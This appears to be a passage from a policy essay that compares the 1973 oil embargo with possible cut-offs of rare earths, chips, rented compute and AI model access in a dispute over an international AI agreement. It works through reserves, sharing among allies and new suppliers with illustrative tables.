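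Sellers also stand to lose different amounts. Higher prices made up for the Arab producers' lost sales, but a company that stops serving some of its customers cannot expect the same. It may quickly find new customers, though. *Chips and Chokepoints* (Regan, 2026) reports on a lecture in which Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, described the largest American technology companies as struggling to get enough compute. If that is still true when a dispute breaks out, an American chipmaker could sell the withheld chips at home. China would also lose little by withholding rare earths, because they make up a tiny part of its exports.

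### Rare earths and other minerals

Rare earths are 17 metals with special magnetic and optical properties. They go into the magnets of electric motors, including those in hard disks, cooling fans and chipmaking machines. Factories also use small amounts of other minerals whose supply China dominates, such as gallium and germanium, to make some kinds of chips.

In April 2025 China began to require export licenses for seven rare earths. On October 9 it announced much broader rules. They added five more elements and some processing equipment, and applied for the first time to goods that foreign companies make with Chinese rare earths (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026). The United States has long controlled chips in a similar way. China soon suspended the October rules for a year as part of a deal with Washington. In November 2026 it extended the suspension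 by only two months (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The April rules are still in force.

In *Today's Rare Earths Conflict Echoes the 1973 Oil Crisis*, a commentary for Carnegie China, Camba (2025) argues that licensing gives a supplier a different kind of power than an embargo does. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths and makes nearly all the magnets. Under China's October rules, officials would decide on exports shipment by shipment. They could approve one company's application, delay another's and reject a third's without announcing a cut-off. Mines elsewhere offer little protection, because they often send their ore to China for refining. Camba thinks stockpiles cannot solve the problem either, although this is truer of ore than of finished magnets.

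The comparison is useful, but most of the harm in 1973 came from the production cut and the higher price, not from the embargo. Refusing a license comes closer to what the embargo was supposed to do, because it can hurt one buyer without affecting the others.

In 2024 China used this precision to ban exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States but not to other countries. It suspended that ban in November 2025, and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the suspension runs until January 27, 2027. A separate ban on selling goods with military uses to the American armed forces stayed in place throughout. Resale could weaken such bans, because a trader in a third country could buy gallium legally and send it on, and the amounts are small enough to hide more easily than a tanker of oil.

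Price also matters less than it does for oil. Camba reports that the price of the oxide used in the strongest magnets rose by 40 percent in 2025, to $88,000 a metric ton. That is an increase of about $25 a kilogram. If an electric car's motor contains half a kilogram, the car costs about $13 more to make. The manufacturer can easily afford that, but it cannot finish the car without the magnet. A shortage of rare earths therefore does most of its damage by stopping production, whereas most drivers in 1973–74 could still get fuel but had to pay more or wait longer for it.

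The threat to mineral supplies seems to have worked in 2025. Within weeks of the October announcement, Washington agreed to pause one of its own export-control rules for at least a year, while the Arab producers got little more than declarations from most importers in five months. But the 2025 deal also covered other disputes, so the pause cannot be attributed to the threat alone, and a trade rule is easier to give up than a policy on a war.

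Cutting off minerals would affect AI slowly, because a finished data center needs hardly any more of them. A shortage would first affect the companies that make machines and components, then chip production, and only then the amount of compute. It would hurt carmakers and weapons manufacturers much sooner, so a government that withheld rare earths in an AI enforcement dispute would probably be counting more on those manufacturers' complaints than on any effect on AI.

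Helium, which chipmakers use to cool silicon wafers, is an exception among these materials. Factories cannot easily store it for long because liquid helium gradually boils away in its containers. Qatar normally produces about a third of the world's helium, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz held up that supply in 2026. Qatar had no quarrel with the chipmakers and wanted to sell. The shortage threatened companies making new chips, but the chips already in data centers could run without helium.

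### Advanced chips and the machines that make them

A few companies dominate each stage of chip production. Scher and colleagues report that the American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and that TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Probably only two or three of TSMC's plants can run the process used to make most AI chips. Two or three companies make most of the fast memory the chips need. All the advanced plants depend on ASML's machines, which print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light.

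TSMC's share of the world's advanced processor supply is now larger than any single country's share of oil supply was in 1973. But making chips depends on many more suppliers than producing oil does. In the lecture Regan describes, Miller said that no country could make even a moderately advanced chip alone, and that the United States depends on Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China for critical steps. Any of several countries could therefore stop production, but the others could retaliate. If the Netherlands withheld ASML's machines, for example, the United States could withhold components that go into them.

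A cut-off would only slowly reduce the compute a country already has. Suppose a country has doubled the computing power it buys every year, and each chip lasts five years. Its purchases over the past five years could then be counted as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units, for a total of 31. If supply stops, the oldest and smallest batch wears out first, so after one year the country still has 30 units. A rival that started with the same stock and kept doubling its purchases would have 62.

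| Years after the cut-off | Share of its original compute the country still has | Its compute as a share of the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 48% |
| 2 | 90% | 23% |
| 3 | 77% | 10% |
| 4 | 52% | 3% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

After two years the country has lost only a tenth of its compute, but its rival has more than four times as much. The second column is probably too pessimistic for the later years. Companies often replace working chips because newer ones are cheaper to run, and they would keep the old ones longer if they had no choice. Slow replacement delayed the savings from more efficient cars, but it would help a country cut off from new chips.

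Better methods could also make up for missing chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. After two years at that rate, the country in the table could do about eight times as much with its remaining compute as it could at the start. It would still fall behind a rival with access to the same methods. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would also ban much of the research that produces such improvements.

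How much the gap matters depends on how strict the agreement's limits are and whether members obey them. If all members obeyed strict limits, no rival would be doubling its compute, and a country without new chips would lose ground only as its old ones wore out. The draft would let the council cap chip production at roughly the level needed to replace old chips and expand modestly. The cap is partly meant to prevent stockpiling, so members could not easily build up a reserve of chips against a cut-off. The third column matters if the accused country really is breaking the limits and is also withholding the chips. The states trying to enforce the agreement would then fall further behind that country each year.

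Replacing a lost supply of chips would take much longer than building new data centers. Finke puts the fastest construction of a leading data center so far at about four months, but building that quickly depends on being able to buy the chips. Scher and colleagues think a country starting without chips or a chip industry might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure it needs. China already had some chip production when the United States restricted sales, and in November 2026 Bessent thought it was still probably many years behind. He has an interest in saying that American policy works, but Miller also holds that China has not managed to make the most advanced chips and machines.

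A chip seller can also choose how good a chip each buyer gets. The United States lets China buy Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, with a license, but nothing better. According to Bessent, Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to develop their own chips. OPEC lost customers in a similar way after 1979, but the United States may keep its advantage longer because better chips are hard to make.

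### Remote access to compute and models

A country can use chips it does not own. An engineer in Shanghai can rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center without anything passing through customs. Rented compute is therefore easier to reroute than oil. If one data center turns a customer away, another with similar chips can do the same work within days.

The United States tried to close this route in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from avoiding export controls by using data centers in third countries. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the rule requires foreign data centers serving companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba to identify the end users. Sales of chips to Indonesia,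 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need extra licenses, because the US government thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on.

Saudi officials who tracked their oil through foreign refineries in 1973 could count the tankers, but a data center operator has to find out who its customer really is, and the customer can use a foreign company as a front. It is too early to know how well the American rule works.

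Access to a finished model is easier to control, since its owner usually decides who may use it. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to cut off all foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for all customers, Americans included.

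The order did not come from a dispute between states. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the government cited national security and lifted the restrictions after a review. Access began to return on July 1, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. But the episode shows how fast such a cut-off can take effect. Anthropic's customers had far less than the six weeks that European importers had in 1973, while tankers were still at sea.

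The suspension also shows that a seller can find it hard to single out buyers even when it controls every connection. Anthropic evidently had no quick way to separate foreigners from Americans. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. With such controls, a future order could cut off one country without affecting American customers. Washington could then use the order with less harm at home, which would make the threat more believable.

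The damage from losing a model depends on whether another company will sell something nearly as good. The June 2026 order covered only two models from one company, so most customers could switch. If Washington ordered all American companies to cut off a country, that country would have to use weaker or non-American models and would need enough chips of its own to run them.

The keys that Finke describes would make chips as easy to cut off as remote access. Scher and colleagues mention kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's large chip clusters, although their draft does not require them. They also suggest locks that would stop a chip from working unless several countries kept renewing their approval. Such devices would make it much easier to punish a violator. They would also let a violator that held keys shut down its accusers' data centers,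 so the chips those countries had already installed would no longer protect them from a cut-off.

### Published model weights

A model's weights are a large file of numbers. Once a company has published them, its government cannot get them back, because anyone may already have a copy. A copy does not wear out, and one country can use it without leaving less for others. No form of oil works this way. The nearest equivalent is a more efficient car, because no supplier can take away the fuel savings.

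China's proposed export controls leave room for this kind of publication. On October 16, 2026, China released a draft list that adds 40 technologies to those it bans or restricts for export. Of these, 23 concern AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defense or important government systems. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy abroad any models containing restricted technology, but that technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt.

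The draft also exempts access through programming interfaces, which let foreign customers use a model that stays on the Chinese company's computers. That access is the easiest kind to withdraw later, so the exemption would leave China able to cut off those customers. This may not be the exemption's purpose. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any particular country, and a government protecting technical secrets would worry more about copies of a model than about its answers.

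Published weights are a limited substitute for access. A user still needs chips to run them, and a large model used by a whole country needs many. The weights also go out of date. Finke cites an estimate that the best American models are about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. If Chinese companies published their best models immediately, a country that lost access to American models would fall back by about seven months. It would fall further behind if Chinese companies delayed publishing or stopped.

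An agreement to limit AI could end the publication of powerful new models, because its members would not want them to spread beyond their control. Models published before the agreement would remain available to all sides. If the accused country cut off access to its own models, the enforcing states could still use the published ones, but they could not take those away from the accused country.

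## What the oil responses could do for importers of AI inputs

After 1973, oil importers prepared for the next cut-off by storing oil, agreeing to share it, looking for other suppliers and learning to use less. Countries that import AI inputs could do the same, but none of these measures would help with every input. The table gives a rough judgment of what each measure could do in the first year or two of a cut-off.

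| | Stocks | Sharing with allies | New suppliers | Using less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths and other minerals | A lot, if governments buy early | A lot, if the allies keep their own supply | Little at first | Some |
| Advanced chips | Little, because they lose value in storage | Some, through allies' data centers | Very little | A lot, except against rivals |
| Chipmaking machines | Spare parts only | Very little | Very little | Very little |
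| Remote access to models | Nothing to store | Some | A lot, through published models | Some |

### Reserves of minerals and chips

The United States has begun to build a mineral reserve. Shawn Regan's *America Doesn't Need to Copy China to Beat It on Rare Earths* reports that President Trump has announced a $12 billion plan to stockpile critical minerals, though Regan would rather rely on markets. Phil Flynn's *To win the AI race, America must unleash energy dominance or fall* compares the reserve, Project Vault, to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve.

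Twelve billion dollars is a lot of money for such small markets, and is more than half of what the oil in the petroleum reserve cost at its peak. But the government has to choose what to buy. Alex Yergin (2026) points out in *The Pooling Solution* that the official US list contains sixty critical minerals, so an equal split would leave $200 million for each.

How much $200 million buys depends heavily on timing. According to GZERO Media's *Rare earths aren’t so rare in China* (2026), a kilogram of one material cost $9 inside China in October 2026 and $1,150 outside. $200 million would buy about 22,000 metric tons at the Chinese price but only 174 at the foreign price. Such a gap could not last in the oil market, because traders would ship cheap oil to where it was expensive. China's export licenses stop traders from moving minerals this way.

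China's export licenses also make it harder to build a reserve. The United States could fill its salt caverns with oil from any country that would sell. But Chinese officials who approve exports one shipment at a time could turn down a company that orders more than its factories use. Importers would have to build their stocks slowly, during years when China had no particular reason to refuse.

Existing stocks have already been useful. After China restricted gallium exports, the price outside China doubled. CSDS (2025), a research center in Brussels, wrote that only the remaining Japanese, European and other stockpiles were preventing shortages in those countries' critical industries.

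A mineral reserve can also hold materials in the wrong form. Oil importers faced this problem in 2026, when they had plenty of crude in storage but not enough diesel. Ore is even less useful than crude in a crisis, because China does most of the refining. A reserve of refined metals or finished magnets would help sooner, but magnets come in many shapes and grades, and officials would have to guess which ones manufacturers will need.

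Storing advanced chips makes much less sense than storing oil. Oil is as useful after ten years in a cavern as when it was stored, but a chip loses value because newer ones do more work for the same money. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, and two years later the same money buys one twice as fast. The stored chip is then worth about $15,000, a loss of $7,500 a year. Adding 5 percent interest on the purchase price brings the yearly cost of storage to $9,000, or 30 percent of the chip's price, compared with 5 percent for oil. A stored chip also does no work, so a country that can afford extra chips should install them. In a cut-off, it could then move them from less important uses to more important ones.

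### How large a mineral reserve would have to be

A reserve only has to last until lower consumption and other suppliers can make up for the lost imports. For example, a hypothetical country uses 100 units of a mineral each month and loses 60 of them in a cut-off. It can reduce its monthly use by 10 units. Other suppliers provide 15 extra units in the first month, and that amount rises by 2 units each month. The reserve has to cover the rest.

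| Month | Lost | Saved | From other suppliers | From the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| 2 | 60 | 10 | 17 | 33 |
| 6 | 60 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| 12 | 60 | 10 | 37 | 13 |
| 18 | 60 | 10 | 49 | 1 |

From the nineteenth month on, the country no longer needs its reserve. By then it has used 35 + 33 + ... + 1 = 324 units, a little over three months of normal consumption. If other suppliers add 4 units a month instead of 2, the country needs the reserve for only nine months and uses 171 units. Saving 20 units a month instead of 10 has almost the same effect, reducing the total to 169.

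Such a reserve would cost very little compared with closing a car factory. If one unit is a metric ton of the oxide used in the strongest magnets, which cost $88,000 a ton in 2025, 324 units would cost about $28.5 million. Interest at 5 percent would add about $1.4 million a year.

The example's weak point is its assumption that other suppliers respond at once. If they need a year to add anything to the first 15 units, the reserve has to hold 709 units. New refineries usually take longer than a year to build, so a government that plans for a long cut-off would need a larger reserve or some spare refining capacity.

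### Sharing minerals with allies

Now suppose this country has four allies, each of which also uses 100 units a month, and the supplier cuts off only the first country. If all five save 10 units each a month, they save 50, and the other suppliers provide 15 more. If the allies share these 65 units, they can replace the missing 60 without drawing on a reserve.

But the supplier could cut deliveries to each of the five countries by 60 units a month. Together they would lose 300 units a month and save 50, while other suppliers would have only 15 extra units to sell in the first month, growing by 2 a month. The five would need 13,924 units in reserve, or about 2,785 each, and replacing the lost supply would take almost ten years. A country that plans alone can easily overlook that its allies expect to buy from the same few mines.

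Allies might also be afraid to share supplies. China's October 2025 rules, now on hold, would have required a Chinese license for some foreign goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value, according to Hyperdimensional's *Tough Rocks*. An ally that passed on Chinese magnets, or even motors that contain them, would risk its own licenses. Britain faced a similar choice in 1973 and decided to protect its own oil supply.

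Unlike the IEA's oil-sharing rules, Yergin's proposal would have the United States and its allies combine their purchases. He argues that they could do this fairly quickly, while mines and processing plants take years and may never succeed without reliable buyers.

Joint buying could help a new refinery get a loan. In a hypothetical case, a refinery needs orders for 400 tons a year before a bank will lend it money. Ten manufacturers want 40 tons each, but none will sign a ten-year contract alone, because a competitor might later buy cheaper Chinese material. A joint buyer could sign for all ten. It would also stop them from bidding against one another, as oil importers did in 1973 and 1979.

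Yergin expects pooling to secure supplies immediately and to support new producers later. The immediate benefit seems doubtful. In a sudden cut-off, members of a pool could divide the available supply more sensibly, but they could not buy refined metal that nobody outside China had yet produced.

Several groups of governments now work on mineral supply. Seth (2026), in *Can the US and its allies break China’s grip on rare earths*, describes a June 2026 Washington summit of Pax Silica, a group of countries that want stronger supply chains for AI. Regan mentions a State Department meeting with diplomats from more than 50 countries. The European Union plans, through ReSourceEU, to finance selected projects and set up a coordination center. According to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's critical raw materials predicament* (2025), the plan could relieve a few bottlenecks, such as magnets,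 but does not yet change Europe's dependence much.

The two main duties in the IEA's treaty are to hold a minimum stock and to supply a member that another country has cut off. None of the new groups appears to require either. They are closer to the Washington conference of February 1974, where oil importers agreed that they had a common problem, than to the treaty the importers signed nine months later.

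### New mines, chip plants and published models

New mineral supply is coming, but slowly. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*, a 2026 policy paper, predicts that most projects in the United States and allied countries will not reach scale before about 2035. The consulting firm McKinsey forecasts that producers outside China will still meet less than 20 percent of world demand in 2035 for dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets working at high temperatures, according to Fortune's *America's manufacturing Achilles heel* (2026).

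The second projection is a little less alarming than it sounds because China also uses a lot of these metals. If China used 60 percent of the world's supply, for example, other countries would need only the remaining 40 percent, and their own producers could cover up to half of that. With a reserve and lower consumption, this might be enough, but it would come nine years from now.

Investors in mines and refineries have the same worry as those who paid for North Sea oil. Once a plant outside China is running, Chinese companies could lower their prices until it loses money. The US government has therefore guaranteed the mining company MP Materials a ten-year minimum price of $110 a kilogram for the main ingredient of rare earth magnets. If the market price fell to $70, the government would pay the other $40. It has also bought about 15 percent of the company.

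This guarantee is stronger than the $7 minimum oil price of 1976 because it is a contract with one company and does not depend on Congress approving an import tax later. It could still lose value to inflation, as the 1976 minimum did. Unless the contract adjusts for it, inflation of 3 percent a year would reduce $110 to about $82 in today's money by the end of the ten years.

A guarantee for one company also leaves the others exposed. In *Beijing's Critical Raw Material Weapon*, a study for the EU Institute for Security Studies, Joris Teer (2026) proposes a joint price floor for Europe, the G7 countries and partners such as South Korea and Australia, backed by tariffs and by public purchasing rules that favor members' own materials. A joint floor would prevent manufacturers in one member country from undercutting those in another by using cheaper Chinese metal.

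Kirsten Asdal, Tom Koch and Tao Tan (2026) argue in *America Didn't Lose Its Rare Earth Industry. It Sold It* that markets have not solved the problem because private investors care about cost, while China also values control. A refinery that is slightly too expensive in normal years looks like a bad investment to a bank, but it could be worth many times its cost to the rest of the economy during a cut-off. The argument for a government oil reserve is much the same.

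China can also delay the suppliers that would replace it. It has put controls on processing equipment and technical help as well as on minerals, and RealClearWire's *China's Mineral Power Play Will Succeed—Until It Doesn't* (2025) argues that this delays the opening of plants elsewhere. Arab governments could not delay North Sea oil in this way, because American and European companies already knew how to drill there.

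Governments may overreact by trying to produce everything at home. Hugo Bromley, Eyck Freymann and Kazuto Suzuki, in a paper for Japan's Institute of Geoeconomics, consider this almost always a mistake. They point out that countries that are neither American allies nor adversaries produce about a third of the world's output, and that including them in new supply chains keeps costs down. They also warn that companies seeking subsidies exaggerate how essential their products are. This warning is useful when reading much of the writing on rare earths, since mining companies and their investors gain from alarm.

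Chips are far harder to replace than minerals, and a new chip plant protects against only some cut-offs. If the United States built enough plants to do without Taiwan, those plants would still use machines from the Dutch company ASML. They would help if Taiwan stopped its exports but not if the Netherlands did. After a Dutch cut-off, the machines already in the plants would keep working for a while, so spare parts and trained engineers would matter more at first than new machines.

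A country that loses access to foreign AI models can respond fastest by replacing them. It can download an open-weight model the same day, and it may already have a copy. Governments could prepare cheaply by testing which open-weight models can do the work that hospitals, banks and public offices use AI for, and by keeping enough chips at home to run them. These models would be somewhat worse than the best foreign ones, but most of this work does not need the best model.

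### A year without new chips

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests had been falling about 13-fold a year. Nothing comparable happened with oil. American cars and light trucks took 20 years to cut their fuel use per mile by a third.

A country without new chips would get only part of the benefit. Some of the fall probably comes from better chips and competition among sellers, both of which the country would have lost. It would still benefit from better methods, as long as other countries publish them or its own researchers find them. For training a model, better methods may account for a fall of about threefold a year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite.

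An imaginary country starts with 100 chips. Each month it normally buys 8 more and loses 1 to wear, so after a year it would have 184. If its supplier cuts it off, it has 88 after a year. The last column of the table shows how much its remaining chips can do if methods improve threefold a year, with the starting level set at 100.

| Months after the cut-off | Chips without new supply | Chips with normal supply | First as a share of second | Work the remaining chips can do |
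|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| 6 | 94 | 142 | 66% | 163 |
| 12 | 88 | 184 | 48% | 264 |
| 24 | 76 | 268 | 28% | 684 |

In absolute terms, the country is much better off after a year than before the cut-off. Because methods have improved, its 88 chips do as much work as 264 did at the start. But a rival with the same methods has 184 chips, which do as much work as 552 would have done then. The country still has only 48 percent as much computing power as its rival.

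The size of a useful reserve also depends on whether the country wants to maintain its fleet or keep up with its rival. To keep its fleet at 100 chips for a year, it would need 12 spares. To keep up with its rival, it would need 96, almost as many chips as it started with. If storing a chip costs 30 percent of its price each year, the annual cost of storing the larger reserve would be about the price of 29 new chips.

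Allies could help by renting out their data centers. If four allies with fleets of the same size keep buying normally, the five countries together have 824 chips after a year, or about 165 each if shared equally. The cut-off country would get back most of what it had lost, and the others would each give up about a tenth of their computing power. Unlike oil, computing power can be shared without shipping or customs clearance, so this could begin within days. A chip seller could threaten to cut off the allies too, but they would keep the chips they had already installed.

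For most users, the absolute loss matters more. A hospital that uses AI to read scans needs the system to keep working, whether or not another country has twice as many chips. Demand may grow, however. People drove more when cars became more efficient, and they may use AI much more as it becomes cheaper, so the importing country could run short of chips even if each task needs fewer.

Armies and AI companies care more about their position relative to rivals. Governments in an AI enforcement dispute would too if the accused country were secretly training a more capable model. In a dispute over a lesser violation, such as a refusal to admit inspectors, governments could probably accept slower growth for a year.

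Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how chip controls could change the balance between the United States and China. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute Chinese companies can use, including what they rent abroad.

| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
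|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limits on chips and rented compute | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |
| Chinese companies may rent from American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |

If China faced strict controls but succeeded in making its own chips, it would be as far behind by 2030 as if it could rent American compute but failed to make enough chips. So a country's own production can matter as much as its supplier's policy over a few years, though it matters much less over a single year. Strict controls would double the gap in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times.

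### Why importers might hold out

Importers of AI inputs would have more time than oil importers had in 1973, because data centers can keep running without new minerals. Carmakers and weapons manufacturers would run short sooner, but a reserve large enough to last through the whole adjustment would cost little. A government with such a reserve could tell its manufacturers that they would not have to close.

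China also has reasons not to cut off supplies completely. The EUISS, which published Teer's study, notes that China raised its exports of most critical materials again in the second half of 2025, but kept them below earlier levels and under strict control. Stopping them altogether would have set off an all-out effort to find other suppliers, a risk that OPEC's members recognized too late, after the price increases of 1979–80.

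Bromley, Freymann and Suzuki similarly conclude from Japan's experience that a supplier weakens itself in the long run by using its power. After China restricted rare earth exports to Japan in 2010, Japanese companies and government agencies developed other supply chains and new technology within a few years. In *The Burn and the Choke* (2026), Alvin Camba argues that American chip controls will last longer than China's rare earth weapon. That seems likely, because a rare earth refinery is much easier to copy than ASML's machines.

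Japan's example is encouraging, but its fifteen years of diversification evidently did not convince China that cutting off exports was useless. Early in 2026 China again stopped exporting certain materials to Japan, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that Japanese forces could intervene if China attacked Taiwan.

China's behavior as an importer of chips may be better evidence. It has put up with years of American restrictions without giving up its AI industry, and Rhodium Group describes it as trying to do without American chips even when it could buy some. A government can accept a large loss if it considers the dispute important enough. But China's leaders have less to fear from voters and angry companies than most importing governments do.

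Giving in can also make later disputes worse. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argued after China's October 2025 announcement that concessions on export controls would encourage China to escalate again. In an AI enforcement dispute, giving in would also weaken the agreement, because if sanctions ended as soon as a violator withheld an input, every member with a similar input would know that it could break the agreement too.

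Some American commentators think Washington already held out in 2025. *Stop Hyperventilating About Rare Earths, the China Risk is Overblown*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, describes the outcome as a negotiated cooling-off period in which shipments resumed and new American mining projects continued. This is partly true, but it leaves out what Washington gave in return. The article also argues that China needs the export revenue, which is unlikely because China earns so little from rare earths.

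### Why they might back down

The best evidence that importers would give in also comes from 2025. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* credits China's restrictions with helping to lower American tariffs, halt new limits on technology exports and remove some existing ones. Washington had to bargain for minerals that American companies used to buy freely. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the White House listed among the results a Chinese promise to address shortages of rare earths.

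The mineral threat was probably only one of the reasons for these concessions. But a government faces more direct pressure when factories stop for lack of a magnet than when the oil price rises, because the factories' owners know exactly which policy to blame and can ask for it to end.

China has also maintained the threat. Asdal, Koch and Tan describe how it has suspended its October 2025 controls for one short period after another. Each deadline gives importers a new reason to avoid a quarrel, without China having to give up any sales. A government that wanted to accuse China of breaking an AI agreement would probably hear from its carmakers before it announced any penalty.

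The AI industry might itself ask for compromise. A rare earth shortage would take longer to reach AI data centers than The American Prospect's *Why China Can Collapse the U.S. With One Decree* (2025) suggests. The article argues that a cut-off would stop their construction and, with it, much of American economic growth. But even a delay would be expensive. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculates that delaying an American data center by a year costs its owner more than a doubling of electricity prices would. Companies facing such losses would have a strong reason to lobby against sanctions.

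In *America's freedom to slow A.I. is priced in magnets*, which the website Watts Up With That? also published, Carlo Caro (2026) connects this pressure to slowing AI. He argues that having a lead is a different problem from keeping the policies that protect it. He describes two clocks, one measuring how quickly China can catch up with American AI and the other measuring how long Washington will keep its restrictions once China makes them expensive in some other part of the economy.

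A hypothetical example shows why the second clock matters. Suppose China would need 18 months to catch up while American restrictions were in force, but only 9 months without them. If Washington kept the restrictions, it could pause its own AI development for 18 months before losing its lead. If a magnet shortage forced Washington to drop the restrictions after 3 months, China would have closed a sixth of the gap by then and would close the rest in another 7.5 months. The United States could then pause for only 10.5 months in total.

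According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and others favor strict controls partly because they believe AI that can build its own successors would be dangerous. They argue that if they are right about the danger, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. Rhodium thinks fear of Chinese retaliation will help keep Washington from fully committing to strict controls. If so, the United States might have trouble maintaining even its current restrictions before any agreement to limit AI exists.

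An enforcement agreement would change Caro's problem, because if China accepted limits and obeyed them, the United States would not need a lead to slow down safely. But the agreement would have to survive a dispute, and the enforcing states would then have to keep up their sanctions for longer than the accused country was willing to withhold its minerals or chips.

A mineral reserve would extend that time. In the earlier example, a country with 99 units in reserve would run short after three months, while one with 324 would never run short. This inference from the example is not part of Caro's argument, but it follows the same reasoning. Reserves can keep factories open long enough for a government to act, though they cannot supply the political will to enforce an agreement.

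Without reserves of refined metals and magnets, importers would probably try to get out of any dispute with China that was not plainly serious. They could do this without openly abandoning the agreement, by questioning the evidence, asking for another inspection or replacing trade sanctions with a public protest. With several months' supply in storage, they could probably hold out against a mineral cut-off over a clear violation. If a supplier of advanced chips cut them off, no reserve they could afford would keep them from falling behind, so whether they held out would depend on how much they feared the model that the accused country was training.
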